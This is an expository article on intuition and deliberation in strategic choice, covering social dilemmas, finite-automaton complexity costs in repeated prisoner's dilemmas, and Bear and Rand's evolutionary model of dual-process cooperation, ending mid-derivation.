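# Intuition and deliberation in strategic choice: game-theoretic models and experimental evidence

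## Fast and slow thinking, and the games used to study them

Dual-process theories in psychology hold that people make decisions in two ways. Intuition is fast and takes little effort, but it responds little to the details of the situation. Deliberation is slow and effortful, and it lets a person fit the choice to the situation. Game theory is the mathematical study of choices whose results also depend on what other people choose. Economists, evolutionary theorists and psychologists have combined the two to ask when deliberating before dealing with others is beneficial, and whether people who don't deliberate treat each other better or worse than people who do. Much of this work concerns cooperation, which *The dual-process approach to human sociality* (Capraro, 2019) defines as paying a cost to increase the payoff of one's group.

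### Two kinds of thinking

Psychologists usually describe intuition as fast, automatic, unconscious, associative and prone to bias, and deliberation as slow, controlled, conscious, rule-based and correct. Critics of dual-process theories have pointed out that these attributes often fail to occur together. Evans and Stanovich (2013), in *Dual-Process Theories of Higher Cognition*, agree but argue that this does not refute the theory, because two kinds of process are distinct if a single property reliably separates them. The other attributes, they say, can be typical signs that usually but not always accompany one process or the other.

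They define intuition by its autonomy. An intuitive process runs by itself once triggered and uses little working memory, the small store in which people hold the information they are currently using. Deliberation needs working memory because it involves hypothetical thinking, in which people have to keep a supposition in mind without confusing it with their beliefs about the real world.

Evans and Stanovich give an example from research on reasoning: no addictive things are inexpensive; some cigarettes are inexpensive; therefore, some addictive things are not cigarettes. The argument is tempting to accept because its conclusion is true. To see that it fails, one has to imagine a world in which the only addictive things are expensive cigarettes, and cheap, non-addictive cigarettes also exist. Both premises hold in that world, but the conclusion is false. Imagining such a world is deliberation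 in Evans and Stanovich's sense, however long it takes.

Speed and effort are signs of the two processes but do not define them. Deliberation is usually slow because working memory holds little and handles things one after another, but a person can also apply an explicit rule quickly and carelessly. Researchers dispute whether a fast decision in a game is an intuitive one. Deliberation is also not always the better guide. Intuition does well in what Evans and Stanovich call a benign environment, which offers familiar and useful cues and contains nobody who adjusts their behaviour to exploit people who rely on those cues. In a game, the other players may be trying to exploit such people.

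Theorists also disagree about how the two processes combine. In some theories they run side by side and compete. Evans and Stanovich hold that intuition supplies a default answer, which deliberation may override. Game theorists have mostly worked with a simpler picture, described by Bear, Kagan and Rand (2017) in *Co-evolution of cooperation and cognition*, in which intuition uses few resources but is inflexible, while deliberation is flexible but uses more. Even when deliberation is not tiring, it takes time and attention that could have gone to something else, and a person who stops to think may miss the chance to act. Bear and colleagues add that the contrast is one of degree. Deliberation goes wrong when people lack information, become confused or look only for reasons to do what they already wanted, and intuition can pick up simple cues, such as whether a stranger seems to belong to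 one's own group.

### The prisoner's dilemma and the public goods game

The basic game in this literature is the prisoner's dilemma. Each of two players decides, without knowing the other's choice, whether to cooperate or to defect. A player who cooperates pays a cost *c* to give the partner a benefit *b*, where *b* is larger than *c*. A player who defects does nothing. With *b* = 4 and *c* = 1, the values that Mosleh and Rand (2018), in *Population Structure Promotes the Evolution of Intuitive Cooperation and Inhibits Deliberation*, use in their simulations, a player earns the following:

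| Player's own choice | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 3 | −1 |
| Defect | 4 | 0 |

Defecting earns a player one unit more whatever the partner does, because it saves the cost *c*. But two players earn 3 each if both cooperate and nothing if both defect. A game in which each player earns more by defecting, but all earn more if everyone cooperates than if everyone defects, is a social dilemma.

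Game theorists predict behaviour in such a game by looking for a Nash equilibrium, a combination of strategies from which no player can gain by switching alone. Mutual defection is the only one here, because each player earns 1 more by defecting whatever the other does (4 rather than 3 if the other cooperates, 0 rather than −1 if the other defects). This equilibrium is strict, meaning that a player who switches alone does worse. Strictness matters to evolutionary theorists because a lone newcomer with a different strategy then earns less than everyone else, so the strategy cannot spread through the population.

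The public goods game extends the dilemma to a group. Suppose that each of four players receives $4 and decides how much of it to put into a common fund. The experimenter doubles the fund and divides it equally among the four, whether or not they contributed. The table gives a player's final earnings if everyone contributes either all or nothing:

| Player's own choice | No other player contributes | One other does | Two others do | All three others do |
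|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep $4 | $4 | $6 | $8 | $10 |
| Contribute $4 | $2 | $4 | $6 | $8 |

Each dollar in the fund is doubled, and the contributor gets back a quarter of that, or fifty cents. Someone who contributes $4 therefore ends up with $2 less than if they had kept the money, whatever the others contribute. But if everyone contributes the full amount, each player leaves with $8, compared with $4 if no one contributes. Players can also contribute part of their money, so experimenters can measure how much a person cooperates as well as whether they do.

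In a group of four, the dilemma exists only when the multiplier is between one and four. Below one, contributing reduces the group's total money, and above four, each contributed dollar returns more than a dollar to the giver. *Reflection does not undermine self-interested prosociality* (Rand and Kraft-Todd, 2014) uses this by comparing multipliers of two and six. At six, the contributor gets back $1.50 for each dollar, so a purely selfish player should contribute everything.

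### Repeated play and the stag hunt

In a one-shot game, the players meet once and the choice has no later consequences. Experimenters usually keep the players anonymous too, so that nobody can gain a reputation. In a repeated game, the same partners play many times, and each can base their choices on what the other did before. The best-known such strategy is tit-for-tat, which cooperates in the first round and then copies the partner's last move. Models often set it against "always defect", which never cooperates.

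Suppose two players play the prisoner's dilemma above for ten rounds, and each must choose one of these two strategies at the start. Two tit-for-tat players cooperate throughout and earn 30 each. When tit-for-tat meets always defect, it loses 1 in the first round and defects from then on, so it ends with −1 and its partner with 4. Two players who always defect earn nothing. Tit-for-tat is now the best reply to itself, since 30 is more than 4, and always defect is still the best reply to itself. The repeated game therefore has two equilibria, while the one-shot game had one.

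As the number of rounds grows, the gain and loss of the first round matter less to the average payoff. Mosleh and Rand take the limit of infinitely many rounds, where two tit-for-tat players average 3 per round and every other pairing averages zero. Mutual defection is still an equilibrium in this limit, but no longer a strict one, because a player who switches to tit-for-tat loses nothing.

A game with one cooperative and one uncooperative equilibrium resembles the stag hunt. In this game two hunters choose separately between stag and hare. A hunter can catch a hare alone, but a stag only with the other's help. With typical payoffs:

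| Hunter's own choice | Other hunts stag | Other hunts hare |
|---|---|---|
| Stag | 4 | 0 |
| Hare | 3 | 3 |

In the stag hunt, it is an equilibrium for both hunters to hunt stag, and also for both to hunt hare. Both do better in the stag equilibrium, but hunting hare is safe. Unlike in the prisoner's dilemma, a selfish hunter who expects the other to cooperate wants to cooperate too, so the obstacle to cooperation is doubt about what the other will do.

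Risk dominance is a way of choosing between two such equilibria. One equilibrium strategy risk-dominates another if it earns more in a population where half the players use each. In that population, a stag hunter earns 2 on average and a hare hunter earns 3, so hare is risk-dominant even though both hunters would earn more by hunting stag together. Hunting stag is worthwhile only if a hunter believes the other will do so with a probability of at least three quarters. Belloc, Bilancini and colleagues (2019), in *Intuition and Deliberation in the Stag Hunt Game*, call the range of beliefs above that threshold the basin of attraction of stag, which is one quarter wide for the payoffs in the table.

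The same calculation gives a very different result for the ten-round prisoner's dilemma. In a population split evenly between tit-for-tat and always defect, tit-for-tat earns 14.5 and always defect earns 2. Tit-for-tat earns more whenever the chance of meeting another tit-for-tat player exceeds one in 27. Bear and colleagues use risk dominance to predict which of several equilibria natural selection will favour, because the risk-dominant strategy can spread from a wider range of starting populations.

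Repetition can give a social dilemma a second, cooperative equilibrium, and Belloc and colleagues point out that concern for reputation or fear of punishment by others can do the same. Some games, however, do not reward doing what the other player does. In the hawk-dove game, each player does best by yielding to an aggressive opponent and being aggressive towards a yielding one.

### Two opposite predictions

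The standard theory predicts that players will defect in a one-shot social dilemma, however long they think. Many people cooperate anyway, and two explanations for this give deliberation opposite roles.

According to Rand and Kraft-Todd's account of the social heuristics hypothesis, people turn strategies that succeed in daily life into automatic responses, which come to mind first in an unfamiliar situation. Deliberation then adjusts behaviour to the situation at hand. Most people in the societies where experimenters recruit deal repeatedly with the same partners, have reputations to lose and may face sanctions, so cooperation usually benefits them, and they bring the habit into the laboratory. If they stop to think, they notice that the stranger they are playing with can neither reward nor punish them, and they keep the money. The hypothesis therefore predicts that people who have less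 opportunity to deliberate will cooperate more in a one-shot dilemma.

The hypothesis also implies that this effect should disappear under some conditions. A person who lives among defectors will have learned to defect, so deliberation should not make them less cooperative. Someone who has taken part in many one-shot experiments may have formed new habits. When cooperation is in a player's own interest, as in the public goods game with a multiplier of six, deliberation gives the player no reason to stop cooperating.

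The self-control account reverses the order of the impulses, so that selfish desires come first and people need self-control to act on prosocial ones. *A neural trait approach to exploring individual differences in social preferences* describes this as the classic assumption. Kocher, Martinsson and colleagues formalize it in two stages in *Strong, Bold, and Kind*. A person first either notices or fails to notice a conflict between a selfish impulse and a better judgment to cooperate, for instance because a social norm requires it. Someone who notices no conflict contributes nothing. Someone who notices one decides how hard to resist the impulse, weighing money, the discomfort of giving less or more than others give on average, and the effort self-control takes. For simplicity, the model leaves out people whose first inclination is to contribute, on whom the social heuristics hypothesis rests.

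Kocher and colleagues write about self-control. To predict hurried decisions from their work, we also have to assume that people have less self-control under time pressure or while occupied with another task. Given that assumption, people with less opportunity to deliberate should cooperate less in a one-shot dilemma.

The two accounts disagree about the aim of reflection as well as the first impulse. Under the social heuristics hypothesis, a player who deliberates in a one-shot dilemma looks for the choice that earns the most. In the model of Kocher and colleagues, the player also cares about matching what others give, so may decide after careful thought to make a contribution that costs money. Both accounts allow for people whose choices deliberation doesn't change (habitual defectors in the first, people who notice no conflict in the second), so an experiment that finds no effect of deliberation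 would not by itself refute either. When there is an effect, its direction is better evidence for distinguishing them.

### Where models put the cost of thinking

To model these ideas mathematically, a theorist has to decide what to deduct from a player's payoff for. One option is a complexity cost, a deduction that grows with the demands of the strategy, for instance with the number of states it must distinguish. Tit-for-tat, which requires remembering the partner's last move, therefore has a higher complexity cost than always defect, which requires keeping track of nothing. The deduction applies to any player who adopts the strategy, even if the complicated part is never used.

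A model can also attach a cost to deliberation. In the model of Bear and colleagues, this cost, *d**, varies between interactions because it is higher when a person is busy or short of time. The player deliberates when *d** is no higher than his or her threshold, *T*, and otherwise acts on intuition, which has no cost.

Theorists can also assume that each further step of reasoning about other people takes effort. A player may choose a best reply to someone who follows a simple rule, or think one step further and choose a best reply to a player who has already reasoned that way. In such models, a player keeps reasoning until the next step no longer seems worth the effort.

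## Equilibrium models that charge players for complex strategies

Game theorists began penalizing complex strategies in the 1980s, in work on repeated games. The usual theory of these games lets a strategy depend on everything that has happened so far, and it rules out few outcomes. Under the folk theorem, any pair of average payoffs that two players could produce together can occur in equilibrium if they repeat the prisoner's dilemma forever and care about their averages, provided neither averages less than they would from mutual defection. Rubinstein (1986), in *Finite Automata Play the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, asked which of these outcomes remain when the players also prefer simple strategies to complex ones.

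### Strategies as machines

Rubinstein's players do not decide each move as it comes. At the start, each chooses a finite automaton, a simple machine that then plays the whole game. The machine has a limited number of states. Each state fixes a move, and a rule determines the next state from the current one and the partner's latest move. The strategies introduced earlier, together with always cooperate, look like this as machines:

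| Machine | State | Move in this state | Next state if partner cooperates | Next state if partner defects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | 1 (start) | Cooperate | 1 | 1 |
| Always defect | 1 (start) | Defect | 1 | 1 |
| Tit-for-tat | 1 (start) | Cooperate | 1 | 2 |
| | 2 | Defect | 1 | 2 |

The strategy of always cooperating needs only one state because nothing the partner does changes its behaviour. Tit-for-tat needs two, one for each move the partner could have made in the previous round. A strategy that answers a defection with exactly three rounds of punishment needs at least four, one for cooperating and three to count the rounds of punishment.

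Rubinstein's complexity cost is a fee charged in every round for each state in a player's machine, whether or not the machine uses it. The fee is so small that it only breaks ties, so the player chooses the machine with the fewest states among those that achieve the highest average payoff.

### Why tit-for-tat unravels

Suppose two people both play tit-for-tat, with *b* = 4 and *c* = 1 as before. They cooperate in every round and average 3 each, which is the most anyone can average against tit-for-tat. But neither machine ever enters its defecting state. The first player can remove that state, which leaves a machine that always cooperates, and still average 3.

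The first player now never retaliates, so the second player can raise their average payoff from 3 to 4 by always defecting. The first player then averages −1 and does better by always defecting too. Both now average zero, and neither can improve on that, because no machine earns more than zero against one that always defects, and none has fewer than one state.

Tit-for-tat deters defection with a punishment state that it enters only if the other player defects. Even the smallest charge for keeping that state therefore upsets the equilibrium. Rubinstein points out that if states are free, finite machines can still support essentially every outcome that the folk theorem allows, so the restriction to finite machines does not cause the problem by itself.

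### The payoffs that survive

Rubinstein and Abreu (1988), in *The Structure of Nash Equilibrium in Repeated Games with Finite Automata*, show that in every equilibrium of this game, each state of both machines is used at some point, since a player could drop an unused state at no loss. They also show that the two machines must have the same number of states. Hernández and Solan (2014), in *Bounded Computational Capacity Equilibrium*, explain that this is because a player never needs more states than the opponent's machine has to earn the highest possible payoff against it.

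Charging for states also rules out some plans that the players could otherwise sustain. Suppose they plan to cooperate for two rounds, let the second player defect in the third, and repeat the cycle. The first player cooperates in every round, but needs three states to track when the second player may defect. Since the second player's machine follows the schedule anyway, the first player can merge the three states into one and earn the same payoff. The merged machine responds the same way to an agreed defection and to cheating, so the second player can then cheat.

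In equilibrium, therefore, whenever one player repeats an earlier move, the other must also repeat the move they made at that time. In the prisoner's dilemma, this means the players either always make the same move as each other or always make opposite moves.

Full cooperation can survive in the first kind, if the players begin by showing that they can punish. One example is a two-state machine that starts by defecting, cooperates once its partner has also defected, and goes back to defecting whenever the partner defects against it later. Two such machines defect once and then cooperate for ever, so they average 3. A player who drops a state earns less against this machine. Always defect averages 2, because it earns 0 and 4 in turn, and always cooperate averages −1, because the machine never leaves its defecting state.

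Rubinstein's semi-perfect equilibrium is stricter because it requires that neither player would want to change machines at any later point in the game. The defect-first pair does not meet this requirement, because each player can discard the defecting state after the first round. Players can therefore punish only with states that they keep using in the ordinary course of play.

Taking turns meets this condition. One machine defects until the partner cooperates, cooperates once in return, and then goes back to defecting. The partner's machine follows the same rule but starts by cooperating. If a player fails to cooperate when it is their turn, the partner's machine stays in its defecting state, which it already uses in every cycle. With *b* = 4 and *c* = 1, each player averages 1.5 per round, half of what they would earn if both cooperated in every round.

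| What players care about | Average payoffs possible in equilibrium (*b* = 4, *c* = 1) |
|---|---|
| Payoff only | Any pair the players can produce in which neither averages less than 0 |
| Payoff, then fewer states | Equal averages from 0 to 3 each, or a total of 3 shared between them |
| Payoff, then fewer states, at every stage of the game | 0 each, or a total of 3 shared between them |

### Two ways to bring cooperation back

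The player who drops the punishing state ignores how the partner will respond. In *Bounded Rationality, Strategy Simplification, and Equilibrium*, Chen (2010) has players take that response into account. In a lean equilibrium, a player simplifies only if the other player would still have no profitable deviation afterwards. For example, the grim trigger is a two-state strategy that cooperates until the partner defects and then defects forever. Two grim-trigger players form a lean equilibrium, because if either switched to always cooperating, the other would start defecting. The same argument protects tit-for-tat. Lean equilibrium is better suited to two partners who can observe and anticipate each other's rules than to a large population, in which nobody would adjust to one person's simplification.

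Hernández and Solan keep the usual equilibrium concept but change two other assumptions. Each state of a machine has a real cost, which they let shrink towards zero, and players may choose at random among several machines. Every payoff pair that the players can produce is then possible in equilibrium again, as long as each player earns more than the other could limit them to.

Their construction has three phases. First, both players defect for a very long time, which puts the punishment on the path of play. They then play a fixed sequence of cooperation and defection blocks. Finally, they repeat the pattern that gives the intended payoffs, with their machines reusing some states from the second phase.

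In some of these reused states, a player accepts either move from the partner without retaliating. A partner who knew which states these were could exploit them, but players choose them at random, and a wrong guess triggers the long punishment. Finding them would require a much larger machine, whose memory would cost the partner more than the exploitation would gain. If memory were free, or its cost only broke ties between strategies with equal payoffs, a player would build the larger machine and the equilibrium would fail. The cost must therefore be high enough to discourage searching but low enough that players do not cut back their own machines.

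In the worked example in Hernández and Solan's proof, both players defect in one sixth of rounds, both cooperate in one third, and the first player cooperates alone in the remaining half. With *b* = 4 and *c* = 1, the average payoffs would be 0.5 for the first player and 3 for the second. This combination cannot occur in Rubinstein and Abreu's model because the two averages are unequal and do not add up to 3. But by the conditions in the proof, each machine in this example needs more than 67,000 states. The result is good evidence that the earlier restrictions depend on their assumptions, but it is not a plausible description of how people cooperate.

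### Evolution with a positive cost

In evolutionary versions of the game, strategies with higher payoffs spread through a population, and nobody has to work out an equilibrium. van Veelen and Garcia (2012), in *In and out of Equilibrium II*, deduct a fixed amount *k* per state from a player's average payoff. They build on David Cooper's 1996 paper, which showed that cooperation can persist in such a model. For every average payoff between those from mutual defection and mutual cooperation, some strategy earns close to it and is neutrally stable if *k* is small enough. A strategy is neutrally stable if no rare newcomer earns more than the residents, although some may earn the same.

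Every machine needs at least one state, so we can ignore the first and charge tit-for-tat *k* for its second. In a game without end, the row player's average payoffs are then:

| Row player's strategy | Partner always cooperates | Partner plays tit-for-tat | Partner always defects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | 3 | 3 | −1 |
| Tit-for-tat | 3 − *k* | 3 − *k* | −*k* |
| Always defect | 4 | 0 | 0 |

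A few tit-for-tat players in a population of defectors earn almost nothing from their encounters but still bear the complexity cost *k* of a second state. If a share *x* of the population plays tit-for-tat and the rest always defect, tit-for-tat earns 3*x* − *k* and always defect earns 0, so tit-for-tat spreads only if *x* exceeds *k*/3. That threshold is one player in 30 at *k* = 0.1 and one in 300 at *k* = 0.01. Without the complexity cost, any positive share would be enough.

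A population of tit-for-tat players has no such protection. A newcomer who always cooperates earns 3, while the residents earn 3 − *k*. But against a defector, always cooperate loses 1 and tit-for-tat loses only *k*, so tit-for-tat does better once defectors exceed a share *k* of the population. If always cooperate becomes common before then, defectors can move in and earn 4. The population can thus cycle from defection to tit-for-tat to unconditional cooperation and back to defection.

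van Veelen and Garcia prove that always defect resists every possible newcomer, including those with more complicated machines. There is a minimum share, the same for all newcomers, below which none of them can spread. They also consider games that end at some point, with a probability δ of another round after each one. Tit-for-tat then also loses something in the first round against a defector, so the barrier does not vanish even when states are free. At δ = 0.85, it needs a starting share of about 6 per cent. If δ is below *c*/*b*, which is one quarter here, always defect is the only neutrally stable strategy.

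Cooperative equilibria are weaker because a harmless change can make a harmful one possible. For example, the defect-first machine described above has a variant with the same two states that ignores defection once cooperation has begun. The variant costs the same as the original and behaves identically against itself and the original, so it can become common by chance. Defectors can then exploit it, because it never returns to its punishing state. Van Veelen and Garcia show that every cooperative equilibrium in their model can be invaded indirectly in this way.

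The order in which a model compares payoffs and complexity can change which strategies are stable, even when complexity only breaks ties. In the infinitely repeated prisoner's dilemma, tit-for-tat and always defect both average zero against always defect. Ken Binmore and Larry Samuelson's 1992 criterion next compares their payoffs against tit-for-tat, where tit-for-tat averages 3 and always defect averages 0. It counts states only if the strategies are still tied. Always defect is therefore unstable, and any stable strategy eventually cooperates in every round when it plays against itself. Oscar Volij's 2002 criterion counts states before making the second payoff comparison, which makes always defect the only stable strategy.

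### How much cooperation the simulations show

Van Veelen and Garcia's simulations show that populations can cooperate even when states are costly, although the stability results might suggest that they would end up defecting. The simulations used costs of 0.1, 0.01, 0.001 and zero per state, with payoffs of 3 for mutual cooperation and 1 for mutual defection. In the infinitely repeated game, a cost of 0.1 brought cooperation close to zero. As the cost fell, average cooperation rose towards its level at zero cost.

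In a finite population, a strategy with a slightly lower payoff can become common by chance. Suppose that a newcomer among defectors starts by defecting and then copies its partner's previous move. It defects against everyone around it, so its only disadvantage is the amount *k* deducted from its payoff for having a second state. If *k* is tiny, the strategy can spread by luck. A player who always cooperates can then do very well, because these partners cooperate from the second round on. A smaller *k* also makes tit-for-tat last longer, since *k* is the only advantage that always cooperating has over it.

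A larger population has the opposite effect. At *k* = 0.01, one tit-for-tat player in a population of 100 exceeds the threshold of one in 300, but a population of 1,000 would need four. Larger populations also make it less likely that chance will outweigh a small complexity cost. The published version, *In and out of equilibrium II* (2019), concludes that average cooperation can lie anywhere between zero and its level without complexity costs, depending on the cost and population size.

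Cooperation does not become complete even when the penalty for each state is almost zero. Some machines cooperate with copies of themselves only part of the time and permanently punish any departure from that pattern. These machines can persist because a new machine cannot elicit more cooperation from them without triggering the punishment.

### Charging for something other than states

Ho (1996), in *Finite automata play repeated prisoner's dilemma with information processing costs*, compared two penalties for complexity among automata playing a prisoner's dilemma with a limited number of rounds. A genetic algorithm, which copies and alters the more successful strategies, produced each new generation. The first generation mostly defected. Without a penalty, the population came to cooperate. Cooperation broke down when Ho penalized automata for their size, but developed as before when Ho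 penalized them for changing state often.

The difference makes sense because tit-for-tat breaks down when players drop the punishing state. Two tit-for-tat players who cooperate never change state, so a charge for changes never applies to them and gives them no reason to drop that state. Van Veelen and Garcia caution that Ho's runs lasted only 100 generations, which they think is too few for strong conclusions about size penalties.

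A complexity cost can support cooperation when the number of rounds is fixed and known. In the standard theory, players defect throughout such a game because both will defect in the last round, which leaves no reason to cooperate in the round before, and so on back to the first. *Algorithmic Rationality* (2014) gives a version in which players pay for memory and tit-for-tat is an equilibrium. Against tit-for-tat over ten rounds, the best deviation is to cooperate nine times and then defect. This earns 31 instead of 30, but the player has to keep count of the rounds, which is not worthwhile if the extra memory costs more than one point. Tit-for-tat must also cost no more than always cooperating, which earns the same 30. Neyman's *Cooperation, Repetition, and Automata* obtains cooperation in such games by limiting the size of the machines without charging for them.

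### What a count of states measures

Neyman defines a strategy's number of states as the number of different plans for the rest of the game that it can call for, depending on what has happened. A player using a strategy with more states has to tell apart and remember more situations, so the number of states is one reasonable measure of mental effort. Chen adds that a complex strategy may be harder to learn and more likely to go wrong.

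The count deliberately leaves out the work of finding the best rule, so Rubinstein's players may calculate without limit before the game and economize only on carrying out the result. It also ignores how complicated the rules for moving between states are. According to *Equilibrium Thresholds in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma with State Costs* (2026), Jeffrey Banks and Rangarajan Sundaram included this complexity in 1990 and found that players then choose the one-shot equilibrium in every round, which in the prisoner's dilemma means defecting.

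*Body-Reservoir Governance in Repeated Games* (2026) makes a related criticism, that a tit-for-tat player must observe the partner's move, recall the rule and select a response in every round, and that each step uses energy. Eliaz (2003), in *Nash equilibrium when players account for the complexity of their forecasts*, instead penalizes players for complicated expectations about the other player. Experimenters have since measured how burdensome people find rules of different complexity to carry out.

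For the dispute over first impulses, the most important limitation of counting states is that always cooperate and always defect both have one state. The model therefore counts them as equally easy and cannot predict which comes to mind first.

Counting states also ignores habit. Rubinstein notes that the cost of maintaining a state does not fall when the player has used it before, whereas a person who has reciprocated favours for years may do so without effort. Because the charge applies to the whole rule, a player also cannot think hard about one encounter and rely on habit in the next, as players can in models with a cost of deliberation.

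## An evolutionary model in which players can pay to deliberate

*Intuition, deliberation, and the evolution of cooperation* (Bear and Rand, 2016) models players who can act on intuition in some encounters and pay to deliberate in others. Natural selection shapes both what they do by intuition and how much they will pay to deliberate. Bear and Rand concluded that selection can favour an impulse to cooperate that deliberation restrains, but never an impulse to defect that deliberation overrides.

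### The games and the players

In each encounter, two players meet at random. With probability *p* they are in a repeated prisoner's dilemma, and with probability 1 − *p* in a one-shot one. Each chooses between tit-for-tat and always defect, which in a one-shot game are simply cooperation and defection. As before, the repeated game never ends, and players receive their average payoff per round. With *b* = 4 and *c* = 1, the row player earns:

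| Player's own choice | One-shot game, partner cooperates | One-shot game, partner defects | Repeated game, partner cooperates | Repeated game, partner defects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 3 | −1 | 3 | 0 |
| Defect | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Bear and colleagues restate the model in full. They use the repeated game to represent any encounter with future consequences, and in it they set both payoffs to zero whenever only one player cooperates.

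A player who relies on intuition responds the same way in both games, while a player who deliberates learns which game it is. The deliberation cost *d** is equally likely to take any value between 0 and *d*.

Four numbers describe a player: the probability of cooperating by intuition, the probability of cooperating after discovering that the game is one-shot, the probability of cooperating after discovering that it is repeated, and the threshold *T*, the most the player will pay to deliberate. A player with threshold *T* deliberates in a share *T*/*d* of encounters and pays *T*/2 on average when doing so. If *d* = 1 and *T* = 0.5, the player deliberates in half of encounters and pays an average of 0.25 each time, or 0.125 averaged over all encounters.

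To find a player's expected payoff, Bear and colleagues average over who deliberates. Let *q* = *T*/*d* be the player's chance of deliberating and *q*′ the partner's. The expected payoff is then

*qq*′π(both deliberate) + *q*(1 − *q*′)π(only the player deliberates) + (1 − *q*)*q*′π(only the partner deliberates) + (1 − *q*)(1 − *q*′)π(neither deliberates) − *qT*/2,

where each π is the player's average payoff over the two kinds of game in that case.

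Two of the four numbers are easy to find. A player who discovers that the game is one-shot always earns more by defecting. In a repeated game, cooperating earns more than defecting if there is any chance that the partner cooperates, and the same otherwise. That leaves the best intuitive response and the best threshold to find.

### How much a cooperative habit is worth correcting

Take a player who cooperates by intuition. In repeated games this is the right response to another cooperator, so deliberation changes nothing. In one-shot games it wastes *c*. Before deliberating, the player does not know which game this is, so the expected saving from finding out is *c* multiplied by the chance that the game is one-shot. Deliberation is worthwhile whenever it costs less than that, which gives

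*T* = *c*(1 − *p*).

Bear and colleagues report this threshold for the dual-process cooperator, a player who cooperates by intuition and uses deliberation to defect in one-shot games. The threshold does not depend on the benefit *b*, because defecting in a one-shot game saves *c* whatever the partner does and has no effect on what the partner gives.

With *c* = 1, *d* = 1 and *p* = 0.5, the threshold is 0.5. The player deliberates in half of all encounters, and so cooperates in every repeated game and in half of the one-shot games. For these values of *c* and *d*, the chance of cooperating in a one-shot game always equals *p*. If 80 per cent of games are repeated, the player cooperates in 80 per cent of the one-shot games, because deliberating is rarely worthwhile when one-shot games are uncommon.

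The model thus formalizes the social heuristics hypothesis, including its prediction that people with less opportunity to deliberate will cooperate more in one-shot games.

To compare this player with others, it helps to work out what the habit costs per encounter. The player wastes *c* in one-shot games when acting on intuition, and pays for deliberation the rest of the time. The average total is

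*c*(1 − *p*)(1 − *T*/*d*) + *T*²/(2*d*).

The best threshold minimizes this loss, and substituting *T* = *c*(1 − *p*) reduces it to *T* − *T*²/(2*d*). At *p* = 0.5 the loss is 0.375 per encounter, with 0.25 from wasted cooperation and 0.125 from deliberation. An intuitive cooperator, who never deliberates, would lose 0.5.

### When cooperating by intuition is an equilibrium

Suppose that everyone else is a dual-process cooperator. A player who acts on intuition gains *b* − *c* by cooperating in a repeated game and loses *c* by cooperating in a one-shot game. Cooperation is the better habit if

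*p*(*b* − *c*) > (1 − *p*)*c*,

and the terms in *pc* cancel to leave *p* > *c*/*b*. With *b* = 4 and *c* = 1, more than a quarter of games must be repeated.

This comparison leaves out the dual-process defector, who defects by intuition but deliberates to cooperate in repeated games. Without deliberation, this player would miss a gain of *b* − *c* in a share *p* of encounters, so the best threshold is the smaller of *p*(*b* − *c*) and *d*. The payoff lost through the habit then has the same form as before, with *p*(*b* − *c*) in place of *c*(1 − *p*).

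The player whose habit would lose less on average therefore does better, and the dual-process cooperator is that player when, again, *p* > *c*/*b*. At *p* = 0.5, the dual-process defector would lose an average of 1.5 per encounter by never deliberating. Since deliberation never costs more than 1, this player always deliberates, at an average cost of 0.5. The dual-process cooperator loses 0.375 on average.

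Bear and colleagues reach the same result: the dual-process cooperator is an equilibrium strategy when *p* exceeds *c*/*b*. But so is the intuitive defector, who always defects and never deliberates, at every value of *p*. Nobody can gain from a population of intuitive defectors by cooperating, and a player who cannot gain by cooperating has nothing to learn from deliberation. With *b* = 4, *c* = 1, *d* = 1 and *p* = 0.5, the payoffs are as follows:

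| Player's own strategy | Partner is a dual-process cooperator | Partner is an intuitive defector |
|---|---|---|
| Dual-process cooperator | 2.125 | −0.375 |
| Intuitive cooperator | 2 | −0.5 |
| Always deliberates | 2 | −0.5 |
| Intuitive defector | 1 | 0 |

The best reply to each kind of partner is to do as the partner does, as in the stag hunt.

### Which equilibrium selection favours

Risk dominance compares the two strategies in a population divided equally between them. The dual-process cooperator pays the cost of the cooperative habit, *T* − *T*²/(2*d*), whoever the partner is. What the player gets in return, compared with an intuitive defector, is *p*(*b* − *c*) from repeated games with another dual-process cooperator, who makes up half of all partners. Both strategies benefit equally from a partner's intuitive cooperation in one-shot games, so that benefit cancels out. The dual-process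 cooperator is risk-dominant if

*p*(*b* − *c*)/2 > *T* − *T*²/(2*d*).

With *b* = 4, *c* = 1 and *d* = 1, the threshold *T* is 1 − *p*, and the condition becomes 3*p* > 2(1 − *p*) − (1 − *p*)², or

*p*² + 3*p* − 1 > 0.

The positive root is (√13 − 3)/2, about 0.303, which matches the .3028 in the supplement to Bear and colleagues' paper. Between 0.25 and 0.303, dual-process cooperation is an equilibrium, but selection does not favour it because a population is more likely to end up with everyone defecting.

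The option of deliberating makes intuitive cooperation easier to establish. Without it, an intuitive cooperator would lose the full 1 − *p* per encounter, so the condition would be 3*p*/2 > 1 − *p*, or *p* > 0.4, the figure Bear and colleagues also give. When *p* is between 0.303 and 0.4, selection favours a cooperative impulse over intuitive defection only because players can sometimes override that impulse.

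The same reasoning shows how many dual-process cooperators a population of intuitive defectors must contain before they start to do better. Their share must exceed the cost of the habit divided by *p*(*b* − *c*):

| Probability that the game is repeated (*p*) | Threshold (*T*) | One-shot games in which a dual-process cooperator cooperates | Share of dual-process cooperators needed to outperform intuitive defectors |
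|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.7 | 30% | 51% |
| 0.4 | 0.6 | 40% | 35% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 50% | 25% |
| 0.8 | 0.2 | 80% | 7.5% |

Willingness to deliberate is therefore zero when *p* is below 0.303. Just above that threshold it jumps to about 0.7, because the favoured strategy changes and most games are still one-shot. It then falls steadily as repeated games become more common, reaching zero at *p* = 1, where there are no one-shot games left to detect.

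The critical value of *p* depends on the payoffs. If *b* is 2 instead of 4, *p* must be above 0.62, and if *b* is 8, above 0.14. Doubling the maximum deliberation cost to 2 raises the critical value from 0.30 to 0.36, since players then correct fewer of their mistakes. Once dual-process cooperation is established, a larger *b* does not change how often players cooperate in one-shot games. Bear and colleagues show that this last result depends on deliberation being infallible.

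### Why intuitive defectors do not start deliberating

Deliberation could in principle work the other way, leading intuitive defectors to cooperate in repeated games. A dual-process cooperator who deliberates saves *c* in a one-shot game whatever the partner does, but an intuitive defector who deliberates and cooperates gains only if the partner cooperates too. In a population of intuitive defectors, the partner cooperates only after deliberating as well.

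If the partner's threshold is *T*′, the partner deliberates with probability *T*′/*d*. The expected gain from deliberating, and hence the best threshold, is then

*T* = (*T*′/*d*) × *p*(*b* − *c*).

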